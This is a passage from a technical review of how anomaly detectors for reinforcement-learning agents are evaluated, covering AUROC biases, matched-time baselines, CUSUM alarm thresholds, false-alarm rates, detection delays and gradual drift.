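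Pooling the episodes helps less than one might expect. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere, a step that is a fraction u of the way through its episode is perturbed with probability u. The positions of perturbed steps then have density 2u and those of nominal steps 2(1 − u), and the probability that a random perturbed step comes later than a random nominal one is

∫₀¹ 2u (2u − u²) du = 5/6

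The step counter would still have an AUROC of 0.83.

A real detector's scores, like a step counter's, can rise with time. Mittag and colleagues note that the errors of learned models typically increase later in an episode, particularly near its end or when the agent makes contact with something. A lander falls through open air before it touches the ground, and a model may well predict the landing less accurately than the fall. The effect is probably weaker in tasks like HalfCheetah, where the robot soon settles into a repeated gait. It should be absent in the pure-noise environment of Nasvytis and colleagues, which fits the prediction-error detector's near-chance scores there.

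Danesh and Fern do not report what their detectors would score on clean episodes, so the size of this bias in their results is unknown. The bias seems unlikely to explain why they found dynamics perturbations harder to detect than sensor perturbations, because the same onset rule applied to both. The absolute values are less reliable, since drift could account for a fair amount of a score such as the average AUROC of 0.80 for LunarLander's dynamics perturbations.

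Researchers had already found a similar problem in ordinary time-series data. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls it "run-to-failure bias". In widely used datasets from Yahoo and NASA, many anomalies appear near the end of the recording, so an algorithm that simply labels the last point as anomalous has a good chance of being right. *PaAno* (2026), which proposes a time-series detector, still lists this among the flaws of common benchmarks, describing anomalies placed only at the end of a series.

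The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests the more general name "nominal-to-anomaly bias" and notes that the bias may be intrinsic to the task, since a system is more likely to work first and fail later than the reverse. That's true of a single machine that breaks, but the measure is still flawed because most runs in deployment end without a fault, and a detector whose scores rose late in every run would raise false alarms in nearly all of them. A test in which every episode contains a perturbation can't reveal this problem.

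### Scoring clean episodes as if something had happened

Mittag and colleagues use two remedies. The first is a *null baseline*. They run clean episodes, label every step from 166 onward "perturbed" even though nothing has changed, and calculate AUROC as usual. A detector without drift should get about 0.5.

The Lyapunov detector scored 0.812 on clean episodes. It finds a moment in the nominal trajectories similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two trajectories move apart afterwards, on the theory that a fault changes how stable the motion is. In LunarLander, that speed evidently changes during normal flights too. Five of the other seven detectors, including the prediction-error detector, scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same episodes.

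The bias can also work against a detector. The kernel density detector got 0.376, so its scores tended to fall during a clean flight. A before-and-after comparison would therefore understate how well it detects a fault.

To correct for drift, Mittag and colleagues propose an adjusted score:

adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. For the Lyapunov detector, whose raw average over the nine perturbations was 0.901, this gives 0.589.

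The subtraction penalizes good detectors too much. Raw AUROC cannot exceed 1, so with a null value of 0.812, a detector that ranked every perturbed step above every earlier step would get only 0.688 after the adjustment. Mittag and colleagues treat the adjusted score as a diagnostic, not a replacement for AUROC, which seems right. The null baseline is useful for showing that a detector's scores drift, but it can't determine how much of a high raw AUROC the drift explains.

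### Comparing the same steps in a clean run

The second remedy, matched-time comparison, takes its negative examples from the same time steps of an unperturbed run with the same random seed, rather than from the steps before the onset.

The step counter now does no better than chance. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because both groups contain the numbers from 166 to 499. The next table compares the two remedies on two real detectors. The adjusted scores come from applying the formula to the averages.

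| Detector | Raw AUROC | Clean episodes with false labels | Adjusted AUROC | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Prediction error | 0.935 | about 0.67 | about 0.76 | 0.874 |

The two detectors have nearly equal raw AUROC. After matching, the Lyapunov detector is close to chance, while the prediction-error detector's AUROC falls by only 0.061. The subtraction would have lowered the prediction-error detector's AUROC by almost three times as much.

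Even with matching, the measure pools all steps after the onset, so drift within that window can hide a real effect. The perturbed score at step 300 is compared not only with the clean score at step 300, but also with the clean scores at steps 200 and 450. Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 at every step, and the perturbation adds a constant 10. At each of the 334 steps after the onset, the perturbed score is higher than the clean score from the same step. But the perturbed score at step 200 is lower than the clean score at step 450, and the AUROC over all pairs is only 0.53. The Lyapunov detector's 0.539 is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't respond to perturbations. Comparing only scores from the same step would be a fairer test.

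A detector can avoid this by removing the drift from its own scores. In their later study of six environments, Mittag and colleagues do this for a detector called ACTI, which compares how well a forward model and a backward model explain each transition. They record the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of its raw score i_t at each step t of 20 clean episodes, and then use

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

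This correction raised matched-time AUROC by 0.009 compared with using a single mean and standard deviation for all steps. The pooling problem was therefore small for that detector, though it could be larger for one with stronger drift. The correction also requires that a given step, such as step 300, fall at roughly the same stage of every episode. That holds for a lander that always starts at the top of the screen, but hardly for a delivery robot that has been driving for hours.

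The same study repeated the null test with 15 detectors, and eight of them, including ACTI, separated the falsely labelled steps of clean episodes. The choice of comparison also changed a conclusion. In a pilot with one policy and before-and-after scoring, access to the agent's actions seemed to raise the detector's AUROC by 0.09. With matched steps and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Mittag and colleagues changed the comparison and the number of policies together, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from each.

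Matching could remove real evidence along with the drift. A permutation test checked for this by randomly swapping the labels "clean" and "perturbed" between each perturbed episode and its twin, in blocks of 25 steps, and recalculating the AUROC. Swapping whole blocks preserves most of the similarity between neighbouring scores. Over 1,000 rounds, all 15 detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones. This confirms that each detector responds to something about the perturbed runs, but a detector can pass the test with an AUROC too low to be useful.

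### When the perturbed run takes a different course

Matching clean and perturbed episodes by step also matches the lander's true state if the perturbation is injected into a recorded episode, but not if it is injected live. At step 300 of a live test, the clean lander may be on the ground while the perturbed one is still hovering.

The detector's scores may then differ because it scores hovering and standing differently even in nominal flights. In this example, a density detector that gives hovering a slightly higher novelty score than standing would be credited with detecting the fault. The opposite error can occur if a prediction-error detector has its highest errors at touchdown and a fault delays the landing. The clean twin then scores higher when it lands, which lowers the AUROC at those steps even though the fault has clearly changed the flight.

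Mittag and colleagues include these downstream effects on purpose. This is reasonable for an operator who wants an alarm when something has gone wrong, such as a lander still hovering when it should have landed. It is less suitable for testing whether a detector responds to the fault itself.

An experimenter could instead compare each perturbed step with clean steps from similar states. That would remove the difference between hovering and standing, but it would also remove the unusual states that density detectors rely on, and there may be no clean step that resembles a lander in a spin. Another option is to compare only the first 10 or 20 steps after the onset, before the flights have moved far apart. This would favour detectors that react quickly over those that need a longer window.

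### Reporting the best result from a grid

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro avoid the usual form of the time-position problem by altering the environment from the first step. Their headline results are biased in a different way, because they test each detector on many altered versions of a task, repeat the test over five trials, and report the best AUROC.

The highest of several noisy results is too high on average. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.70 on each of 50 versions, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest of the 50 results will be about 0.86 on average.

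The appendix to their paper reports all five trials for the selected versions, which reveals part of the bias. The table shows some of the CartPole results.

| Detector | Altered version | Best trial | Mean of five trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Pole length 2 | 0.993 | 0.883 | 0.110 |
| MC DropConnect | Gravity 78.4 | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.168 |
| MC DropConnect | Pole length 2 | 0.987 | 0.880 | 0.107 |
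| MC DropConnect | Push of 1 | 0.921 | 0.791 | 0.130 |
| MC Dropout | Push of 2.5 | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.068 |
| MC Dropout | Cart mass 3 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.018 |

MC DropConnect detected the change in gravity with an AUROC of 0.992 in its best trial, but the other four trials gave between 0.693 and 0.844. Someone who trained it only once would probably get a much less useful detector than the best score suggests.

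Reporting the maximum also favours inconsistent detectors. MC DropConnect's results under changed gravity vary a lot from trial to trial, and picking the best one adds 0.168, whereas MC Dropout's results for the heavier cart hardly vary, and doing the same adds only 0.018. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro take this variation into account when they choose the ensemble as the best detector for CartPole, but a reader who looks only at the best scores would miss it.

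The means remove selection among trials but not among versions, because the appendix covers only the versions on which each detector did best. The ensemble and MC DropConnect share one CartPole version, the longer pole, where their means are practically equal (0.883 and 0.880).

One remedy is to choose the versions before testing any detector, as Mittag and colleagues did with their severity levels, and report the average over all of them. To find out where a detector works best, researchers can select a version using one set of trials and measure the detector's AUROC on that version with new trials.

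## Scoring alarms: detection delay and false alarms

To tell an operator when to stop the robot or take over, a detector has to raise an alarm, and someone has to set the score threshold that triggers it. Ranking measures don't provide this threshold. Once it is set, experimenters measure the false-alarm rate and the detection delay, which is the number of steps from the onset of the perturbation to the alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, so each measure is hard to interpret without the other.

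### From scores to alarms

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a step's score exceeds a fixed threshold. This works well for a sudden large jump, but it treats every step separately, so a score that stays slightly above normal but below the threshold for hundreds of steps never triggers an alarm.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess instead:

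S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here A_t is the anomaly score at step t, μ is the average score on clean data, k is a small allowance for normal variation, and h is the threshold. The total S starts at zero.

Suppose μ = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, and a fault begins at step 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
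| CUSUM total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at step 6. A fixed threshold of 3 would have missed the fault, because no score during the fault reaches 3. It would also have raised a false alarm at an isolated clean score of 4.5, which adds only 3.0 to the CUSUM total.

The reset at zero prevents a long normal period from delaying the alarm. Without it, 100 steps with an average score of 1 would lower the total to −50, and the fault above, which adds about 1 per step, would need more than 50 steps to trigger the alarm.

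Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much CUSUM helps a detector that reads a language model's output and detects when the model starts making things up. With the same score for each token (a word or part of a word) and equally rare false alarms, CUSUM reduced the average delay among detected cases from 17.9 tokens to 13.4. Replacing a linear score with a better, nonlinear one had reduced the delay by 12.9 tokens, so improving the score helped more than adding CUSUM.

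### False alarms per step, per episode and per trial

A false-alarm rate can be a share of nominal steps or a share of nominal episodes, and the two can differ enormously. If a detector raises a false alarm on each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one false alarm in an episode of n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 200-step episodes, this gives:

| Nominal steps with an alarm | Nominal episodes with an alarm |
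|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.005% | 1% |

A detector that raises false alarms on 1% of normal steps would therefore interrupt most normal episodes. To interrupt only 1% of them, it could raise a false alarm on at most about one step in 20,000.

In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts, so fewer episodes contain one than if alarms were independent across steps. With 200-step episodes and a false alarm rate of 1% per step, independent alarms would affect 87% of episodes. If each false alarm lasts 20 steps, the same rate means one burst in every ten episodes, so about 10% of episodes contain an alarm. The per-step rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many episodes contain a false alarm.

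SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty run by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied a stricter standard. Its test environments included Science Birds, a clone of the game Angry Birds, and CartPole3D, the setting for the detector in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022). A SAIL-ON trial is a series of episodes that starts with normal ones and introduces the novelty later. The trial fails if the detector raises an alarm before the novelty appears, even if it later responds correctly to the novelty.

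If any false alarm before the novelty spoils a trial, even a low false-alarm rate spoils many trials. When 50 normal episodes come before the novelty and 1% of normal episodes contain an alarm, false alarms spoil 39% of trials. At 5%, they spoil 92%. But the rule also prevents a detector from getting credit for an alarm that would have happened anyway, which is a serious problem when the false-alarm rate is high.

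### Delays that random alarms could produce

Danesh and Fern apply CUSUM to the scores of several prediction models. They give one threshold (0.01) and one allowance (0.0018), apparently for all seven tasks, although normal prediction errors differ from task to task. Alarms occur on 7% to 20% of nominal steps, depending on the task and model. Danesh and Fern consider this rate too high for practical use and write that it needs to fall by orders of magnitude.

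The average detection delays are short, mostly between 3 and 7 steps, but a detector that fires at random would also respond quickly. If it raises an alarm independently at each step with 10% probability, its first alarm after the perturbation starts comes 9 steps late on average, or 10 if an alarm on the first perturbed step counts as a delay of 1.

The next table shows this comparison for dynamics perturbations. Danesh and Fern's best model, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), predicts a range of possible next observations. The random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The "random" columns give the delay of independent random alarms at the same false-alarm rate, counting an alarm on the first perturbed step as zero delay.

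| Task | RIQN: false alarms | RIQN: delay | Random | Forest: false alarms | Forest: delay | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 9% | 4.2 | 10.1 | 13% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| CartPole | 16% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20% | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| LunarLander | 8% | 6.7 | 11.5 | 14% | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Ant | 7% | 2.6 | 13.3 | 15% | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 2.7 | 9.0 | 14% | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Hopper | 12% | 5.2 | 7.3 | 15% | 7.6 | 5.7 |
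| Walker2D | 11% | 4.4 | 8.1 | 18% | 6.4 | 4.6 |

RIQN is faster than random alarms in every task. The random forest is slower in every task, so its delays are no evidence that it responds to the perturbations at all. (The sensor results include one probable misprint: RIQN's delay of 7.34 in HalfCheetah does not fit the printed average for that row, which a value of 4.34 would reproduce.)

The comparison assumes that random alarms are independent. If false alarms come in bursts with long gaps between them, the wait for the next one is longer than the table shows, and both models look better. Evenly spaced alarms have the opposite effect. A detector that fires on every tenth step has a false-alarm rate of 10% and an average delay of 4.5 steps, close to many of RIQN's results. CUSUM can produce fairly regular alarms if its total restarts from zero after each one, but Danesh and Fern do not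 say whether theirs does.

Researchers can check whether a detector is responding to the perturbation, rather than raising a false alarm by chance, by picking random steps in episodes without a perturbation and measuring the wait until the next alarm. If the detector is responding to the perturbation, its delay after a real onset should be clearly shorter than that wait.

Danesh and Fern also find that the false-alarm rate is nearly the same for sensor and dynamics perturbations, and suggest that missed perturbations may therefore explain the lower AUROC for dynamics perturbations. But the nominal steps all come before the onset, when the perturbation has had no effect, so the two rates should be equal whatever the cause of the lower AUROC. The difference between RIQN's rates in Ant (11% in the sensor tests and 7% in the dynamics tests) is more surprising, since chance should produce a much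 smaller difference over thousands of episodes.

### Calibrating the threshold on clean data

The benchmarks set their thresholds on clean trajectories, but their rules control different things:

- A percentile of the clean step scores controls the per-step rate. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of clean steps raise an alarm.
- A percentile of each clean episode's highest score controls the per-episode rate.
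- The highest score in a set of clean data gives a rate that depends on the amount of data. If the set contains m complete episodes, a new clean episode exceeds their maximum with probability 1/(m + 1).

Under the third rule, a per-episode false-alarm rate of 1% requires 99 clean episodes just to set the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* has 30 for fitting its detectors, and even using all 30 to set the threshold would give a rate of about 3%.

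Nasvytis and colleagues use the second rule with CUSUM totals. Their detector, DEXTER+C, applies CUSUM to the scores of DEXTER, their time-series detector, and aims for a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. According to the printed algorithm, calibration has three steps:

1. Average the anomaly score over half of the held-out clean data.
2. For each episode in the other half, add up the differences from that average and record the highest total.
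3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those highest totals.

During testing, the total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, but the total in step 2 does not. The total with resets equals the total without them minus the latter's lowest value so far, counting the initial zero, so it is never lower and can be much higher. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the threshold is too low and the true false-alarm rate is above 1%.

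With independent scores that vary around a constant average, the false-alarm rate roughly doubles to 2%. It can rise much further if the average clean score changes during an episode, as it does for many detectors. Suppose the score is 1 below its overall average for the first 100 steps and 1 above it for the next 100. Without resets, the total falls to −100 and climbs back to zero, so calibration gives a threshold of about zero. With resets, the total stays at zero for the first 100 steps and then climbs to 100, so every clean episode raises an alarm.

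Some results are consistent with DEXTER+C raising many false alarms. On Haider and colleagues' minor perturbations, which change the original values by only 1%, its average detection time was between 42 and 54 steps in all ten combinations of task and perturbation. A detector responding to such different changes would probably take different amounts of time to detect them, whereas alarms caused by the normal course of an episode would come at similar times. In CartPole, DEXTER+C took 48 steps on average to detect a minor outside force but never detected the severe one. Its false-alarm rate on new clean episodes could settle the question, but Nasvytis and colleagues report only the target rate.

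DEXTER+C also has no allowance k, so its total tends to grow during normal operation until a new episode resets it to zero. If the scores were independent and the threshold were calibrated on 200-step episodes as printed, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 1,300 steps on a robot that ran continuously, whereas a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode would suggest one every 20,000 steps.

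Nasvytis and colleagues do not make it entirely clear when the detection time starts. They define it as the number of steps before the detector classifies the episode as out-of-distribution, which could mean steps since the episode began. But their prediction-error detector takes only 1.1 steps on average to detect some severe perturbations, and under their onset rule the change occurs more than five steps into an episode. Either the count starts at the onset, or these perturbations were present from the first step.

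### How missed detections enter the average

If a detector never raises an alarm after the perturbation begins, the episode has no detection delay. Experimenters can exclude such episodes from the average or assign them a delay, and this choice can change which detector has the shorter average delay.

Suppose one detector catches every fault after 20 steps, while another catches 10% of them after 2 steps and misses the rest. If the average delay leaves out misses, the second detector looks ten times as fast. If each miss counts as a 300-step delay, its average is about 270 steps.

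Nasvytis and colleagues count a miss as the maximum episode length, about 200 steps. If the count starts at a random onset, only about 100 steps remain on average, so a miss adds roughly twice as much to the average delay as an alarm on the last step. Mittag and colleagues count a miss as 334 steps, the full period from the onset to the end of the episode. This is more consistent, but it still depends on episode length. If their episodes lasted 1,000 steps, with the onset still a third of the way through, each miss would count as 667 steps and the same detector would have a higher average delay.

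The average also doesn't show whether alarms were late or missing. For scaled dynamics in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the prediction-error detector (PEDM) has an average delay of 297 steps. It could have raised an alarm about 297 steps late in every episode, or responded immediately in about one episode in nine and missed the others. Reporting both the average delay and the share of faults detected would show which of these happened.

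### Good ranking and late alarms in OOD-RL-Bench

PEDM has the best matched-time AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* and the longest average delay:

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Average delay (of 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
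| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 |

Mittag and colleagues attribute this to PEDM's threshold, which is the highest score on held-out clean data, whereas most of the other detectors use a high percentile. A perturbed step can score higher than a clean step at the same position without exceeding that threshold. For the perturbation that scales movements only when the main engine fires, PEDM's AUROC is 0.636, but its average delay is the full 334 steps, so it gave no useful alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

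The table therefore compares threshold rules as much as detectors. If a detector's threshold is the 99th percentile of clean scores, independent random alarms at the same 1% rate would have an average delay of about 96 steps, counting each miss as 334 steps. At the 95th percentile, the average delay would be 19 steps. Mittag and colleagues do not specify the percentiles in the paper or report the false-alarm rates at these thresholds, so it's hard to judge whether 49.2 steps is fast.

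Some of the shortest delays probably come from false alarms. The time-series detector is the fastest on delayed observations, at 72.6 steps, but its AUROC is only 0.533, and random alarms on about 1.4% of steps would be equally fast. The CUSUM detector is the fastest on the main-engine perturbation, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC is 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

The result for scaled dynamics is more convincing. The time-series detector has an AUROC of 0.899, close to PEDM's 0.927, so it clearly responds to this perturbation. Its average delay is 26.9 steps, compared with 297.3 for PEDM, but this still doesn't establish that it is faster. PEDM might be as fast or faster with a threshold that allowed as many false alarms.

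### Comparing delays at equal false-alarm rates

To compare detection delays fairly, the experimenter first adjusts each detector's threshold so that all of them raise false alarms equally often on clean data. Otherwise, a detector could appear faster just because its threshold was set low.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) shows what can happen without this adjustment. In its task, one agent tells another which landmark to approach, and the reward changes after 20,000 training episodes. The detectors check the agents' per-episode returns for a change. One runs a statistical test on smoothed returns, while the proposed method, PPR, first measures how quickly the smoothed returns are changing. The last column is again based on the assumption that alarms are random and independent.

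| Detector | Average delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Delay of random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on smoothed returns | 103.7 | 298.3 | about 66 |
| PPR | 250.7 | 10.7 | about 1,870 |

The first detector's average delay is less than half of PPR's, but random alarms at the same rate would catch the change even sooner. PPR responds far sooner than random alarms at its own rate would. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also conclude that the first detector raises too many alarms to be practical. These averages cover only three training runs. A third detector, which tests the unsmoothed returns, missed the change in two of the three runs, so its average delay of 18,424 episodes comes from the one remaining run.

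Itkin compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate. He joins the clean texts into one long stream and adjusts each detector's threshold until false alarms are on average 100 tokens apart, a rate of 1% per token. Counting per token keeps the rate from depending on text length.

| Detector | Delay among detected cases (tokens) | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, fixed threshold | 30.8 | 31% |
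| Nonlinear score, fixed threshold | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Delay alone would be misleading here because the recurrent network has the shortest delay but detects the smallest share of cases, perhaps mainly the easy ones. Itkin therefore also reports an average that counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text. These averages range from 56 to 66 tokens, a much smaller spread than for the detected cases alone.

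Equal rates also allow a comparison with the best possible detector. A classical result by the statistician Gary Lorden, which Itkin applies to his task, gives a lower limit for the average delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≥ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average number of steps between false alarms, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence of the change that each new step provides. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of γ, false alarms can become much rarer without a much longer delay.

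In the earlier CartPole example, raising gravity from 9.8 to 11 changed the angular velocity of a leaning pole by about 0.0019 rad/s per step, and the predictor's independent errors had a standard deviation of 0.01. If those errors are Gaussian, then D = 0.0019² / (2 × 0.01²), or roughly 0.02. With one false alarm per 100 steps, the shortest possible average delay is about 250 steps. With one per 20,000 steps, or in 1% of 200-step episodes, the minimum delay is about 530 steps, longer than a full CartPole episode. Making false alarms 200 times rarer only about doubles the minimum delay, but a detector that relied on this predictor would still usually be too late. A more accurate predictor would help more than a different threshold, because halving the standard deviation of its errors would cut the minimum delay to a quarter.

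## Sudden onset and gradual drift

Most benchmark perturbations reach full strength in a single step, but many real faults develop gradually, as when a joint wears out or dirt covers a lens. A detector may take hundreds of steps to flag a gradual change that it would have flagged almost immediately had it been sudden, so results depend on how quickly a perturbation develops as well as on its size.

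### When a perturbation starts and ends

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro alter the environment from the first step of each test episode, so a detector has to recognise the altered environment itself. When the alteration begins suddenly partway through an episode, a detector can also respond to the jump between the normal and altered environments.

Mittag and colleagues start every perturbation at step 166 of 500, and in their follow-up study they start them a third of the way through the episode in all six environments. The fault therefore always begins at about the same stage of the task. A fault that is obvious in mid-air might be hard to detect during a landing, and a fixed onset tests only one of these cases.

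Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Nasvytis and colleagues start perturbations at random times, which covers more stages of an episode but gives detectors unequal amounts of time to respond. Nasvytis and colleagues allow an onset about five steps before the episode ends. Their detector analyses the most recent ten steps, so in such an episode every window includes some unperturbed readings.

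In all five suites, the perturbation lasts until the episode ends. The software for *OOD-RL-Bench* accepts an optional end step, but the published tests don't use it. A few faults, such as sensor dropout, are intermittent, but steps where the fault is absent still count as perturbed. The suites therefore don't measure how quickly a detector stops raising alarms after a fault ends.

CUSUM, the running total of excess scores, can be slow to stop signalling an alarm after a fault ends. Suppose the slack is 0.5, the threshold is 5, and a fault raises the score by 1 for 100 steps. The total grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 50. After the fault ends, the total falls by 0.5 per step, so the alarm continues for about 90 more steps unless the detector resets the total after an alarm.

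None of the five suites tests two perturbations at once.

### Sensor drift and ramped dynamics

Two of the suites include a gradual change. In Danesh and Fern's sensor drift, the injector adds small noise to the chosen sensors, and the noise grows over the trajectory. The noise's size parameter is 0.005 in Acrobot, 0.0002 in CartPole, 0.0001 in LunarLander and Ant, and 0.00002 in the other three tasks.

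The paper gives no formula for the drift. The simplest reading is that the error equals the parameter times the step number, but this gives a LunarLander error of only 0.05 after 500 steps. Drift reduced the LunarLander agent's return by 84 points, three times the reduction from independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The errors therefore probably add up from step to step. It is also unclear whether the error starts growing at the onset or at the beginning of the episode, in which case a late onset would begin with a jump.

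The gradual drift in *OOD-RL-Bench* is a slow version of its scaled dynamics. The injector multiplies each of the lander's movements by a factor that rises in a straight line for 200 steps and then stays constant. At n steps after the onset, the factor is

1 + 1.5σ · min(n/200, 1)

where σ is the severity. At a severity of 0.8, movements are 6% too large after 10 steps, 60% too large after 100, and 120% too large from step 200 on. Mittag and colleagues intend this to imitate mechanical wear, such as a joint that stiffens or runs out of lubricant. Real wear would usually take far longer than one landing.

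### A step and a ramp of the same final size

A noise-free example shows how much a ramp delays CUSUM. The slack is again 0.5, and the alarm comes when the total reaches 5.

- **Sudden shift:** The score rises by 1 at the onset and stays there. Each step adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, so the alarm comes after 10 steps.
- **Ramp:** The score rises by 1/200 per step. For the first 100 steps the rise is no larger than the slack, so the total stays at zero. After m further steps it is m(m + 1)/400, which first reaches 5 when m = 45. The alarm comes after 145 steps.

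For a ramp that rises by r per step, with slack k and threshold h, the delay is approximately

k/r + √(2h/r)

The first term, 100 steps here, is the time the ramp takes to exceed the slack. The second, about 45 steps, is the time the total then takes to reach the threshold. Halving the slack to 0.25 shortens the delay from 145 steps to 95 for the ramp, but only from 10 to 7 for the sudden shift. With real, noisy scores, a smaller slack would also cause more false alarms.

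If the ramp levelled off at 0.5 or below, this detector would never raise an alarm.

### Labels that start before the evidence

Both suites label every step from the onset as perturbed, including the first steps of a ramp, when almost nothing has changed. A detector that scores those steps as normal gets a lower AUROC. The loss is about 0.07 if it cannot distinguish the first 50 of 334 perturbed steps from clean ones.

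This effect may explain most of the difference between the gradual and sudden versions of scaled dynamics in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The prediction-error detector, PEDM, has a matched-time AUROC of 0.927 on the sudden version and 0.869 on the gradual one. If both tests used a severity of 0.8, the ramp passes severity 0.1 after 25 steps, 0.2 after 50 and 0.4 after 100. Averaging PEDM's scores from the earlier severity sweep along this path, and using 0.927 after the ramp ends, gives about 0.84. The actual score is slightly higher, so there is no sign that gradual change makes detection harder for PEDM, except that the early perturbations are weaker.

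The false-positive rate at 95% detection is even more sensitive to early labels. At most 17 of the 334 perturbed steps can fall below the threshold, and at step 17 of the ramp the lander's movements are only about 10% too large. PEDM's false-positive rate rises from 17.0% on the sudden version to 48.7% on the gradual one.

Starting the labels later would cause a different problem, because a very sensitive detector's correct early warning would count as a false alarm. An experimenter could instead leave the early steps out of the ranking and report how far the drift had progressed when the alarm came. In the CUSUM example, that would be 72.5% of the final shift. This percentage is easier to interpret than a delay of 145 steps, which depends on the speed of the ramp.

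### How far ahead to predict

A detector can compare each reading with a forecast made one or many steps earlier. Danesh and Fern tested horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps with RIQN, their best prediction model. For the longer horizons, the model uses its own predictions as inputs until it reaches the target step.

At a forecast horizon of 1, AUROC was much lower for sensor drift than for the other sensor faults, and longer horizons improved it significantly. As with a frozen sensor, a one-step forecast starts from a reading that already contains nearly all the error. If the reading drifts by 0.001 per step, the drift adds about 0.001 to the error of a one-step forecast and about 0.020 to that of a 20-step forecast. Longer forecasts also have larger errors without drift, so a longer horizon helps only if those errors grow more slowly than the drift's effect.

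This result also suggests that successive drift errors resemble each other. If the injector drew a new independent error at every step, a one-step forecast would already miss by the full error, and forecasting further ahead would add little.

Longer forecast horizons significantly lowered AUROC for sensors that shut down. The drop to zero is obvious in a one-step forecast, and Danesh and Fern attribute the loss at longer horizons partly to the anomaly score being smeared over time. AUROC varied less with horizon for the dynamics perturbations, where one-step forecasts did slightly better.

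Increasing the horizon from 1 step to 10 lowered the average AUROC across all perturbations in every task, by between 0.009 and 0.059. Choosing a horizon based on these averages would therefore favor 1 step, which was the worst setting for drift.

Danesh and Fern's printed scores do not quite agree with this account. At a horizon of 1, RIQN has an average AUROC of 1.0 on sensor faults in Acrobot, LunarLander and Ant, which would be impossible if the average included a much lower score for drift. The average probably leaves drift out. In Acrobot, RIQN averages 0.890 over all eight perturbations and 0.834 over the four dynamics perturbations, so a perfect score on the other three sensor faults would leave

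8 × 0.890 − 4 × 0.834 − 3 × 1.0 ≈ 0.78

for drift. The same calculation gives between 0.61 and 0.79 in six of the seven tasks. (Walker2D gives an impossible value above 1, so at least one of its scores may be a misprint.) If this is right, the high sensor averages describe only sudden faults.

Longer horizons also increased the detection delay by about the length of the horizon, without reducing false alarms. Danesh and Fern consider at least that much delay unavoidable. But their formula compares the current reading with an earlier forecast, so a sudden jump should raise the score immediately at any horizon. The extra delay may come from how the code assigns scores to steps.

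### Late alarms and the failure of CUSUM

The ramp delayed both of the leading detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*:

| Detector | AUROC, sudden | AUROC, gradual | Delay, sudden | Delay, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.927 | 0.869 | 297.3 | 326.1 |
| Time-series features | 0.899 | 0.799 | 26.9 | 81.3 |

Of the eight detectors, PEDM ranked the gradual drift best but hardly ever raised an alarm. Its average was 326.1 steps. A miss counts as 334 steps, so one alarm at step 176 and misses in the other 19 episodes would produce that average.

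The time-series detector was the fastest, at 81.3 steps. But it took about as long on delayed observations, where its alarms were probably false, so its speed is weak evidence that it was responding to the drift.

Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do well on the ramp, but it had neither the best AUROC on gradual drift nor the shortest delay. One likely reason is that its running total also grows when scores rise during normal flights.

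In an extreme case of this, Hong (2026) found in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* that CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95% on the prediction errors of four simulated robots, even without drift. Hong concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to these errors, which seems too strong. Subtracting the normal score for each step of the episode, as Mittag and colleagues do in their follow-up study, might prevent many of these false positives in tasks where episodes follow a regular course.

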